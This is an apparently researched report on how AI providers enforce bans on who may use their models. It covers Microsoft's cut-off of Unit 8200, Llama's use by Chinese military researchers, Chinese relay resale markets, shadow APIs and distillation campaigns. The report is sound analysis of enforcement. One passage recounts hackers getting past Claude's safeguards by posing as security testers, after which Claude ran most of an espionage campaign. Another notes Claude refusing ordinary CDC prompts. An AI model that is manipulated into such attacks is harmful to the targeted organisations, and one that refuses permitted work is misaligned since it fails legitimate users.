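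This was good evidence of heavy use, but it revealed little about the purpose. A large storage bill could come from phone calls, satellite images or drone video. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments. If people who knew about the programme had not been willing to talk to journalists, the company would probably have stood by the conclusion it reached in May.

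The later investigation, by an outside law firm, also did not examine the contents of the military's data, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation*. Microsoft describes the investigation in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up*, published in June 2026. The company maintains that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, did not know what kind of data Unit 8200 planned to store. It is unclear whether all 11,500 terabytes belonged to the unit.

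In May 2026 EFF, an American digital rights group, joined Amnesty International and others in asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Reports soon followed that the company had fired the head of its Israeli business.

The cut-off may not have disrupted the surveillance much. Unnamed Israeli officials told the press that Unit 8200 had expected the move, had backed up its data, and had suffered no damage to its operations. They had reason to say this even if it was false, but copying data before a supplier closes an account is not difficult, and the Guardian's reporting had given the unit seven weeks' warning.

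### Llama and Chinese military researchers

Once someone has downloaded Llama, Meta has no account to close and no traffic to inspect. In November 2024 Reuters reported that six Chinese researchers had built a military tool called ChatBIT on Llama 2. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The team had trained the model further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and give answers useful to commanders. Researchers at a Chinese state aviation company had also used Llama 2 in work on jamming enemy electronics from the air.

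Meta replied that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it had no practical way to enforce that policy. It could not withdraw the copies, and a lawsuit against a Chinese military institute over a free licence would have achieved nothing.

The case came to light only because the researchers had published papers naming the model. If a unit had published nothing, Meta would have had nothing to find. The papers are evidence of research but not of use in the field, and Reuters could not confirm how capable ChatBIT was. Chinese companies now publish strong models, so the Chinese army has less reason to use Llama.

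The licence still deters users who care about breaking it, so the ban worked best against the companies that Meta later exempted. An American defence contractor with lawyers and a reputation to protect would not have built a product on Llama without permission, which is presumably why Meta wrote the 2024 exemptions.

### What each tool can show and stop

| Tool | What it gives the provider | Main weakness |
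| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract terms | A promise, and grounds to act if the customer breaks it | The provider may never learn of a breach |
| Audit of business records | Volume, location and type of service | Does not show what the work was |
| Engineers on site | Some sight of real work, and someone to ask | The customer decides what they see |
| Technical limits | Can block a request as it happens | Cannot judge what happens after the answer |
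| Withdrawal of service | Stops further use, if the provider runs the service | Comes late, and cannot recall weights or copied data |

Contract terms are weaker against a government than against a company. Tillipman explains that a contractor that disputes the government's conduct normally has to keep working and claim money later. Many AI deals may also fall outside the standard procurement rules, in which case the supplier has only the remedies it negotiated. If a developer supplies the military through a company like Palantir, the limits on use may be in a separate contract between the two companies.

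In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI argues that its red lines are easier to enforce than those in earlier deals, including Anthropic's. Under the agreement, the models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where they might control weapons. OpenAI operates the safety software and updates the classifiers, and its security-cleared staff stay involved.

This probably lets OpenAI see more than Anthropic could, because prompts pass through software that OpenAI runs. But a classifier can't determine from the prompt "rank these phone numbers by how often they call each other" whether the owners are American or whether a judge has approved the search. Engineers with security clearances could ask, though Anthropic's experience with Palantir may discourage them.

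Technical limits can also block customers they were not meant to block. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but government lawyers later cited the refusals against the company. Tillipman asks which part of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon would prevail if the company's software blocked something the Pentagon considers lawful. In his January memo, Hegseth favored models without usage limits on lawful military work, which suggests that the Pentagon would give priority to lawful use.

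Withdrawing service worked for Microsoft because the data and software were on its own machines. Anthropic could only have stopped supplying new versions. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

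### Whether a supplier should have a veto

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. The objection has some force, because a commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will keep working, and voters did not elect the executives of AI companies. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but sees an operational risk when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

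Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. Having to make such a call during a missile attack would be an absurd way to run a defence. But by his account, the calls would have been for exceptions to two limits that the Pentagon would have known about from the start, and would not have given Anthropic a say in each operation.

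The objection is much weaker against fixed limits that both sides agree on in advance. Suppliers of many products refuse some kinds of work, and the customer can go elsewhere. The University of Oxford's *Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* (2026) points out that the Pentagon could have ended the contract or asked for new bids. The California court also accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its vendors. An essay in Lawfare defends that freedom with an example from the other side of politics, in which a future president might want to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing. Anthropic instead disputes the label, which cost it business far beyond the one contract.

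The word "veto" also exaggerates Anthropic's power. To veto a decision, the company would have had to know about it before it took effect, but it could not see the prompts or stop the model.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that law, not suppliers, should set the limits on military AI. A law would bind the military whichever model it used, and the courts, inspectors and legislative committees that enforce it can have a legal right to see classified work, which companies do not have. Companies' limits also change when the contract does, as OpenAI's did within days.

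Official oversight of secret programmes is often poor. Berger argues that courts tend to defer to the government on national security and that agencies under pressure do not restrain themselves, so a company that owns the infrastructure may be the only outside check. But he acknowledges that if companies often cut off security agencies, the agencies will stop depending on them, particularly on foreign ones, and the check will disappear. Officials who spoke to the Israeli press said Unit 8200 had already moved its data out of reach.

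## Access through intermediaries and resellers

Anthropic reached the Pentagon partly through Palantir, a known partner. Most intermediaries are similarly legitimate businesses, and they weaken a role ban only because the provider has to rely on their records. Unauthorised resellers weaken it deliberately, because they sell access to banned users.

### Four kinds of intermediary

| Intermediary | Who holds the end user's details | Who has to enforce the provider's bans |
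| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised cloud platform, such as Microsoft Azure | The customer company knows its staff; the platform knows the company | The platform, when it accepts customers; the provider, where it can see them |
| App built on a model | The app company | The app company, under the provider's terms |
| Open routing service, such as OpenRouter | The service, which may pass on a scrambled identifier | The service, with the provider watching for misuse |
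| Unauthorised reseller | The reseller, if anyone | The provider, alone |

Cloud platforms sign contracts with companies and invoice them, so their records are useful for enforcing a rule on ownership. But a platform that is willing to sell storage and databases to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group may have to refuse it an AI model, one product among hundreds, because the model's supplier prohibits the sale.

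In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies were getting around Anthropic's ban. Some of their foreign subsidiaries used Claude through Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* gives two more examples from the same report. Ant Financial, a Chinese payments company, gave employees corporate Claude accounts, which they accessed through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, let engineers expense personal subscriptions instead of providing access itself.

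Anthropic could have caught Ant with an ownership check, since Ant is one of the best-known companies in China. ByteDance is harder to catch because Anthropic sees an engineer with a personal account and card, and the document connecting the subscription to ByteDance is an expense claim in ByteDance's own files. The ownership rule may not even cover the engineer, because it is about organisations and the account holder is a person.

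These workarounds broke Anthropic's terms but not American or Chinese law, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. A cloud platform that fails to detect a barred customer therefore risks a dispute with Anthropic but not a fine. Fortune (2026) describes a bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend export controls to technology that customers reach through the cloud. If it passed, platforms would have a much stronger reason to check who their customers are.

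App makers have a duty to stop strangers from using their apps as a free route to the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into the resale market. Lenhard found that some resellers send their customers' requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots. A furniture shop might then be paying for its chatbot to answer strangers' programming questions, while the provider sees only the shop's account. Willison wants providers to offer strict spending caps, so that an app stops working once it reaches a set amount. A cap like this protects the shop's money and limits how much model use a reseller can get through any one app.

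Open routing services and unauthorised resellers both take a customer's request, pass it to a provider and return the answer. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them by how they do business. A legitimate channel publishes where it sends requests, belongs to a company that outsiders can verify, has terms of service, and serves only the regions the provider allows. The services the paper calls shadow APIs sell access on their own credentials, do not document where they send requests, and serve restricted regions.

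Even a legitimate service can make role bans harder to enforce. In a joint advisory on distillation, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) complain that some aggregators "automatically obfuscate user metadata". But OpenAI recommends scrambling usernames to protect customers' privacy, which also hides banned users.

### Who does what in the Chinese resale market

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sells to users in mainland China, where many programmers want their models. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, May 2026) describes the market that serves these programmers. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, focuses on Claude because Anthropic's block is the strictest. The businesses at the centre of the market are called "transfer stations" in Chinese, and they advertise fairly openly.

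Account merchants register Claude accounts in bulk or buy them from other people. Other suppliers rent out foreign phone numbers for sign-up checks or provide foreign payment cards. Some programmers study Anthropic's software and notice when its checks change. These suppliers all sell to anyone who pays, and many also serve customers who have nothing to do with AI.

The relay is a server outside China that uses a pool of these accounts. It forwards each customer's request to Anthropic as if the request were its own, then sends back the answer. Customers pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and need neither a foreign bank card nor a VPN. The operator spends much of the time replacing accounts that Anthropic has closed.

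The buyers include students, professors, hobbyists, software companies and people building their own apps. Some are resellers who buy wholesale and sell to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao. Qian finds that almost nobody runs the whole chain. If Anthropic shuts down one relay, the account merchants still have accounts to sell and the buyers still want Claude, so someone else can quickly set up a new relay.

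Another kind of supplier has emerged in response to Anthropic's ID checks. According to Qian, agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America and recruit people to complete the check in person. Software that compares a face with a passport cannot detect this, because the passport is genuine and the face belongs to its owner. Qian points to an earlier black market around Worldcoin, which gives people a digital identity in return for an iris scan. Brokers sold scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30 each.

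Qian's evidence for the recruiting is weaker than for the rest of the market. It comes from informal conversations and desk research, which can't show how many Claude accounts began this way. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* repeats the claim without that caveat. The practice is plausible, since the Worldcoin trade shows that people will sell this kind of check cheaply. Recruits also run a risk, because someone who holds scans of their face and passport could use them to open a bank account or apply for a loan, and the bank would then pursue the recruit.

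Two reports give some indication of the market's size. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* quotes an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants were selling access to Claude. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China*, reports that researchers at the internet security firm Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays over eight days, and later more than 80,000.

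The 80,000 figure is probably not a count of businesses. Qian mentions that some developers who distrust commercial relays build their own, and one business can run many servers. The rise from 10,867 to 80,000 may also come mostly from further searching, since the market seems unlikely to have grown sevenfold in a few weeks.

### How access can cost a tenth of the official price

Qian found prices 70% to 90% below Anthropic's. A common rate was one yuan (about 14 cents) for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar, a discount of about 86%. Chinese developers explain such prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals", meaning that a relay earns money from each customer in three ways.

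Resellers get cheap access by collecting free trial credits, using discounts meant for students and companies, buying other people's unused allowance, and sharing out subscriptions. Anthropic's most expensive personal plan costs $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more out of it than $200 would buy at API prices. If a plan yields $2,000 worth of use at those prices, a reseller who sells all of it at 14 cents on the dollar takes in $280 and makes $80. If it yields only $1,000 worth, the reseller takes in $140 and loses $60. To break even, the reseller needs the plan to yield about seven times what it costs. Accounts bought with stolen cards cost the reseller almost nothing, but Qian couldn't establish what share of the supply they make up.

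The customer chooses a model by name, but the relay decides where the request goes. It can send the request to a cheaper model and label the answer as coming from the expensive one. It can also charge for more text than the customer used. Some of the extra charges are accidental, because a relay that keeps switching accounts loses the discount Anthropic gives for text it has recently processed.

Every question and answer passes through the relay's server, where the operator can keep a copy to sell. Records of programming work are valuable for training other models because they contain real problems, the model's attempts, and signs of which attempt worked. Several Chinese developers have claimed that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their profit from the records.

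Qian treats the sale of records as unverified. Collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but legitimate customers could have made them. If the developers are right that resellers sell records, resellers can charge less for access than they pay for it. Raising the cost of accounts would then hurt the market less than it seems, because resellers also earn money from the records.

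### What the CISPA audit found

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the CISPA research centre in Germany, checked whether resellers, or "shadow APIs", deliver the model they advertise. They started with papers from two 2024 AI conferences that had public code. Of the 92 projects that called a commercial model, 21 used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub for other projects that used the same services. This gave them 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

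The researchers tested three of the 17 services, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and sold all the models the researchers wanted to compare. They bought access to eight models from each service, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model sold by one service). For their main identity check, they sent each endpoint a fixed set of questions and compared the replies with those of known models. An endpoint failed if the closest match wasn't the advertised model. Eleven of the 24 (45.83%) failed.

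The failures were of several kinds:

- Four endpoints looked like a small, freely downloadable model from a different company. Two services that sold GPT-5, for example, seemed to deliver a small Chinese model called GLM-4.
- Two sold DeepSeek's reasoning model and seemed to deliver its ordinary one.
- One looked like an older release of the right model.
- Four looked like a larger or newer model from the right company.

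The last group is odd because a reseller has little reason to supply something better than the customer ordered. The test may have misclassified some of those four. In a trial on endpoints the researchers had built, it wrongly failed 3% of the honest ones and passed 5% of the dishonest ones, but the trial covered only six endpoints.

In the best-known result, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions from the US medical licensing exam through the official API and about 37% through each of the three services. All three of these endpoints passed the identity check, although Qian cites the result as a case of a swapped model. The researchers suspect that the services delivered the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money, but they can't confirm this from outside.

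The three services also agreed with the official model on nearly the same share of the medical questions, about 49.6%. They may have bought from the same supplier, which would fit Qian's description of a chain with specialists at each link, but the researchers do not settle on a cause.

Press accounts by Tom's Hardware and Qian also overstate the audit's scope, describing it as a test of 17 services. The researchers tested three and decline to generalise to the other 14. They worked from September to December 2025, and four of the 17 services have since closed. The audit is good evidence that some popular resellers cheat, but the researchers tested only models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, not Claude.

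If a reseller cheats a banned user by selling GLM-4 as GPT-5, the user still has no access to GPT-5 and the role ban has held, although neither OpenAI nor the user knows it. Estimates of how many people reach American models through relays are therefore too high by an unknown amount.

### Anthropic's accusation of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies had reached Claude through commercial proxy services, and one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

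| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says identified it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised accounts with shared payment methods; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its published product plans |

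Metadata is the information sent with a request besides its text. Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic needed different evidence to detect a campaign than to identify who ran it. It detected campaigns by looking at patterns across accounts. In its example, anyone might write a prompt telling Claude to act as an expert data analyst, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow skill, are hard to explain as ordinary use. Individual accounts probably didn't stand out, since they averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer with a coding agent could reach within days.

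Anthropic identified the labs behind the campaigns largely from metadata, which the labs seem to have been careless about. At least one lab's requests could be matched to the public profiles of its senior staff. A more careful lab might have shown up only as an unexplained pattern, so there may be others besides the three Anthropic named, and some may have been more skilful.

Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House misread the resale market. A White House memo of April 2026, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), accuses mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to evade detection. Qian thinks this makes the proxies sound like something the labs designed, when they are a public market that students also use. Anthropic partly supports this view by saying that the large network mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated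 customers. Many of the 24,000 accounts may therefore have carried mostly ordinary traffic. This doesn't clear the labs, since they could have bought access through a market they didn't create.

### How the accused firms replied

None of the three companies immediately responded to Reuters, according to Babu in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, and TechInformed found no public reply either.

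In June, Anthropic wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out the largest distillation campaign it knew of. Alibaba did not reply to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, but the paper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and the accusation an attempt to hold back China's technology (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China's commerce ministry then denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation was common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of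 Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

Distillation is common practice, as Anthropic concedes, and AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. But that doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts and barred regions. A company could accept distillation as normal and still object to someone who signs up under 24,000 false identities to do it.

The claim about Moonshot and Fable 5 is weaker than the February case. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence. Because of the June shutdown, the public had also had access to Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. That might be long enough to refine a nearly finished model with Fable's answers, but hardly long enough to build one.

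In September the three US agencies named six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's original three, and judged that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. According to their advisory, DeepSeek used a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train models including R1, which came out in early 2025. But the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, so some of the dates or model names must be wrong. DeepSeek may still have done most of what the agencies describe. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, and a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations.

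### What the provider loses when a relay stands in between

If a programmer in Chengdu connected to Claude directly, Anthropic would see a Chinese network address and block the request. When the programmer buys cheap access through a relay, Anthropic sees the address of a rented server, perhaps in the United States. Team Cymru found its first 10,867 relays on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11% of them. Anthropic could block whole hosting companies, but that would also cut off the many legitimate customers whose software runs on those companies' servers.

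Anthropic also loses the programmer's history. His questions may go through one account on Monday and another on Tuesday, and each account also carries questions from dozens of strangers. Such an account looks like one person who writes Python in the morning, asks about divorce law at noon and translates a novel after lunch. That mix may be suspicious, but it doesn't help Anthropic learn anything about an individual user, and most of the behavioural clues that OpenAI uses to estimate age, for example, would be meaningless.

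Qian overstates the problem in writing that American providers do not control inference (the running of the model) for people who come through a relay. The relay controls where a request goes, but a request that reaches Claude runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, and Anthropic's classifiers can still check it. If the programmer asks for working exploit code, a classifier can block the answer without information about who or where he is. Anthropic has more trouble when someone divides a forbidden task into harmless-looking pieces and the relay spreads them over several accounts. So a relay weakens role bans much more than it weakens use bans.

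The third thing lost is the effect of a ban. When Anthropic closes an account, the programmer may notice nothing, because the relay moves him to another one. The reseller does pay for a replacement, though, and how much this hurts the business depends on how quickly Anthropic acts. Suppose a new account costs the reseller $20, and customers pay 14 cents for each dollar of use at official prices. An account that lasts for $400 of use brings in $56, so the reseller makes $36. An account that Anthropic closes after $40 of use brings in $5.60, so the reseller loses more than $14. The break-even point is about $143 of use. These figures are invented, apart from the price, but they show why closing accounts early matters more than closing many of them after they have made the reseller a profit.

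Closing accounts can also harm the wrong person. Some accounts in a reseller's pool belong to people who sold their spare allowance, but others may be stolen. The owner of a stolen account could lose years of conversations because of requests she didn't make.

### Countermeasures and their results

In February, Anthropic announced new detection systems, including some that look for coordinated activity across many accounts. It began sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. It also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. It added the ID checks in April. After the Financial Times report in July, it was widening its detection and closing more accounts.

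Sharing information can reveal the full size of a campaign that may look small to Anthropic, OpenAI and each cloud platform separately. The US agencies also recommend sharing. Team Cymru has given providers the addresses of the relays it found, but the list becomes less useful over time because a reseller can rent a new server with a new address.

In July, reports emerged that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, contained hidden code that could flag users who were based in China or linked to a Chinese lab. *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*, published by The Decoder, reports that the Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar called it an experiment from March against account abuse. Claude Code runs on the user's own computer, so a check inside it could in principle pick up clues that a relay removes. But users had not agreed to a hidden check, and other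 companies' programs that send requests to Claude don't contain it. Alibaba, for its own reasons, banned its employees from using Claude Code and told them to delete Anthropic's models, which had the effect of enforcing Anthropic's ban on its staff.

The US agencies suggest that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way to know. By contrast, an adult whom OpenAI wrongly classes as a minor can see that something has changed and ask for a check. Relays make the problem worse because a lab and a student may send requests through the same account, so both would get altered answers. If the student is in China, he is a banned user too, but a provider could exclude him by closing the account.

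Little evidence shows that these measures have reduced unauthorised access. Anthropic's best result is probably the MiniMax case, where it found the campaign while it was still running and before MiniMax released the model it was training. Yet when Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The US agencies describe operators whose systems switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. They date some of the activity to mid-2026, months after Anthropic's disclosure. In October, IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) summarised a new report of rapid growth in the market.

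These reports don't prove that the countermeasures failed. Better detection finds more campaigns, so a provider whose enforcement was improving might also announce bigger cases each quarter. Nobody can observe how large the market would have been without the controls. The traffic figures are also ambiguous. Team Cymru found 17 relays that sent Anthropic's API 58 times as much data as they received, which it considered consistent with large-scale automated querying. But coding agents also send long files and get short answers back, and a lab that wanted training data would, if anything, want long answers. The researchers couldn't read the prompts and didn't claim to know what the traffic was for.

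The price of resold access would be a better measure of whether enforcement is working. If closures and ID checks made accounts scarce, relays would have to charge closer to Anthropic's own price. In May, a month after the ID checks began, Qian still found discounts of up to 90%, but Anthropic had applied the checks to only a small number of users by then. A higher price by the end of the year would be decent evidence that enforcement was working, though resellers could keep prices down by selling more of their customers' records.

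## What threat reports and enforcement figures show

Resale prices are only indirect evidence of how well enforcement works. OpenAI and Anthropic publish more direct evidence in threat reports, which describe the misuse they found and the accounts they closed. Anthropic also publishes half-yearly totals of bans and appeals. Each company chooses what to publish about its own enforcement.

### How a provider builds a case

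Anthropic's investigations start with leads from detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public material, according to the company's *Threat Intelligence*. Some of OpenAI's cases began with a tip from another company. Meta pointed OpenAI to an account writing pro-Russian articles for African news sites, a case described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). WhatsApp supplied the lead in OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), about a fraud network probably based around the Cambodian city of Poipet.

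The investigators then look for accounts that belong with the first one. They can link accounts through a shared payment card or network address, or through text. In one Russian case, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different names. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI linked a cluster of accounts to a known phishing group, partly because someone had signed up for ChatGPT with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages.

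Investigators need these links because a single request rarely proves anything. OpenAI describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that could be innocent or part of an attack. It looks for patterns of behaviour across many requests.

The next step is attribution, or judging who was behind the accounts, which Anthropic attempts only "where the evidence allows". "High confidence" and "very likely" are strong claims, while "consistent with" is much weaker, because evidence that fits one suspect may also fit others. In 2025 OpenAI closed a cluster of Korean-language accounts used to work on malware. The users' methods overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described, and the accounts were active during working hours in Korea and China. OpenAI found this consistent with North Korean hackers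 but would not make the attribution itself.

Finally, the provider closes the accounts and shares what it has learned with other companies and sometimes with governments. It publishes only some of the cases.

### Police vocabulary and work reports

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI judged likely to come from China. The operators used VPNs to get past OpenAI's block and wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese.

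The operators stood out because they told ChatGPT so much about their work. Their use of a VPN and Simplified Chinese would not have been enough to identify them, since a student in Chengdu also uses both, and so might a permitted user in Singapore who likes privacy.

The operators of the first cluster asked ChatGPT for short English comments, written as if by ordinary Americans, claiming that AI data centres were pushing up household electricity bills. Fake-looking accounts posted these on X next to links to genuine news stories. The operators also asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms and for insults aimed at Li Ying, a Chinese dissident, which ChatGPT refused to write. They then had ChatGPT polish their work reports, one of which explained how to build believable Facebook personas, keep backup accounts and stop Facebook from noticing that the accounts were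 coordinated. OpenAI concluded that the operators probably belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

The police vocabulary came from the second cluster, which made political cartoons about tariffs and technology and asked ChatGPT to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. Its operators also used terms that OpenAI associates with China's public security system when they requested risk assessments of public opinion about protests, petitioning, crowd movements in Shanghai and traffic enforcement. One user called their accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for people who flood platforms with coordinated comments. But a contractor who sells monitoring services to the police would use the same words as a police officer, and OpenAI could not establish which institution the operators worked for. It claimed only that they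 were probably supporting activities in line with the Communist Party's interests.

Both clusters broke OpenAI's ban on users in China the first time they logged in, but OpenAI says it closed their accounts because of the covert campaigning. An American public relations firm that ran the same fake accounts would also have broken the rule against such campaigning, while a Shanghai police officer who used ChatGPT only to practise English might never have attracted attention. OpenAI used the evidence about the operators' jobs mainly to work out who was behind the campaigns.

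The individual comments would not have exposed the operators either, because many Americans sincerely blame data centres for their bills. OpenAI acknowledges that the operators were exploiting an existing concern, and their offence was pretending to be Americans who shared it.

OpenAI also had a commercial interest in this case. It depends on new data centres, and the second cluster seemed to be connected to X accounts that falsely claimed a leak of ChatGPT user data. This interest may have affected the decision to publish the findings, though it doesn't make them wrong. Most of the posts got little or no response, and OpenAI rated the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, a six-step measure of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. A campaign of the same size on a subject that didn't affect OpenAI might not have got its own report.

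### The hackers who posed as testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude Code to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to the Chinese state.

The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude then carried out 80% to 90% of the operation without human help. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

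Anthropic banned the accounts, warned the affected organisations and gave its findings to government agencies and other companies, as The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports. It also added classifiers to detect similar attacks.

Here too the group was banned for its conduct, after Anthropic's rules on region and ownership had failed to keep it out. The hackers' real role mattered afterwards, when Anthropic had to decide whom to warn and how seriously to treat the case. Posing as security testers helped them during the attack, because testers and attackers ask for much the same things. A claim to a role that brings more access therefore needs evidence, as in Anthropic's vetted-access programmes.

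By September 2026 the group's methods had spread. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported finding them among every type of attacker it had investigated, including lone individuals. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign that a government was behind it. Anthropic no longer considers this a reliable sign, so attribution has to depend more on other evidence, such as the choice of targets.

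### Bans that depended on the role

In a few published cases, the user's role seems to have mattered more than the request. In October 2025, OpenAI reported closing accounts that appeared to belong to people linked to Chinese government entities. One user asked ChatGPT to find out who funded an X account critical of the government. Another asked for the names of the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. A third asked for a daily summary of breaking news relevant to China, including sensitive subjects such as the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square massacre.

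A foreign correspondent could make all three requests without breaking any rule. OpenAI treated the activity as a breach of its policy on national security uses, so its decision depended mostly on who it judged the users to be. It did not explain how it linked them to the government, and if it misidentified one of them, it may have banned a journalist.

In a clearer example from the same report, a user whom OpenAI thought was likely connected to a government entity asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when Uyghurs classed as high-risk were travelling. Few people outside a security service or its suppliers would need that proposal, so the request was itself evidence of the user's role.

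### Ten cases side by side

The table adds eight cases to the two described above. The fake think tank case comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Who lost access | Reported by | What pointed to them | Attribution | Return or continuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Stop News" propagandists | OpenAI, October 2025 | Content for the same fake news sites as in 2024 | Russia; consistent with a marketing company | Yes, this was their return |
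| Korean-language malware developers | OpenAI, October 2025 | Overlap with Trellix's findings | None made | None reported |
| "Nine—emdash Line" commenters | OpenAI, October 2025 | Matching posts on X and other platforms | Potentially part of an operation from China | Some of their X accounts stayed active |
| GTG-1002 hackers | Anthropic, November 2025 | Attacks run through Claude Code | Chinese state, high confidence | None reported |
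| User editing reports on "cyber special operations" | OpenAI, February 2026 | The reports themselves | Linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement | The campaign ran without ChatGPT |
| Writer of pro-Russian articles for Africa | OpenAI, February 2026 | Lead from Meta | Likely Russia | None reported |
| "Tech and Tariffs" commenters | OpenAI, June 2026 | Language, police terms, fake-looking X accounts | Likely China, institution unknown | Possible overlap with "Nine—emdash Line", unproven |
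| Scam network around Poipet | OpenAI, July 2026 | Lead from WhatsApp | Very likely Cambodia | None reported |
| Promoters of a fake think tank | OpenAI, August 2026 | AI-generated posts on social media | Very likely Russia | None reported |
| Spies targeting Ukraine and European governments | Anthropic, September 2026 | Methods and targets | Consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group | None reported |

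The provider described a specific lead in only three of the ten cases (the African articles, the Poipet scams and the think tank). For the others, it published the clues it used to identify the users, which may not be what prompted it to investigate. OpenAI may have noticed the police vocabulary only after something else, such as the fake X accounts, had led it to read the prompts. So the cases are better evidence that providers can identify someone they are already investigating than that they can find such a person among hundreds of millions of users.

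### Networks, bans, appeals and reversals

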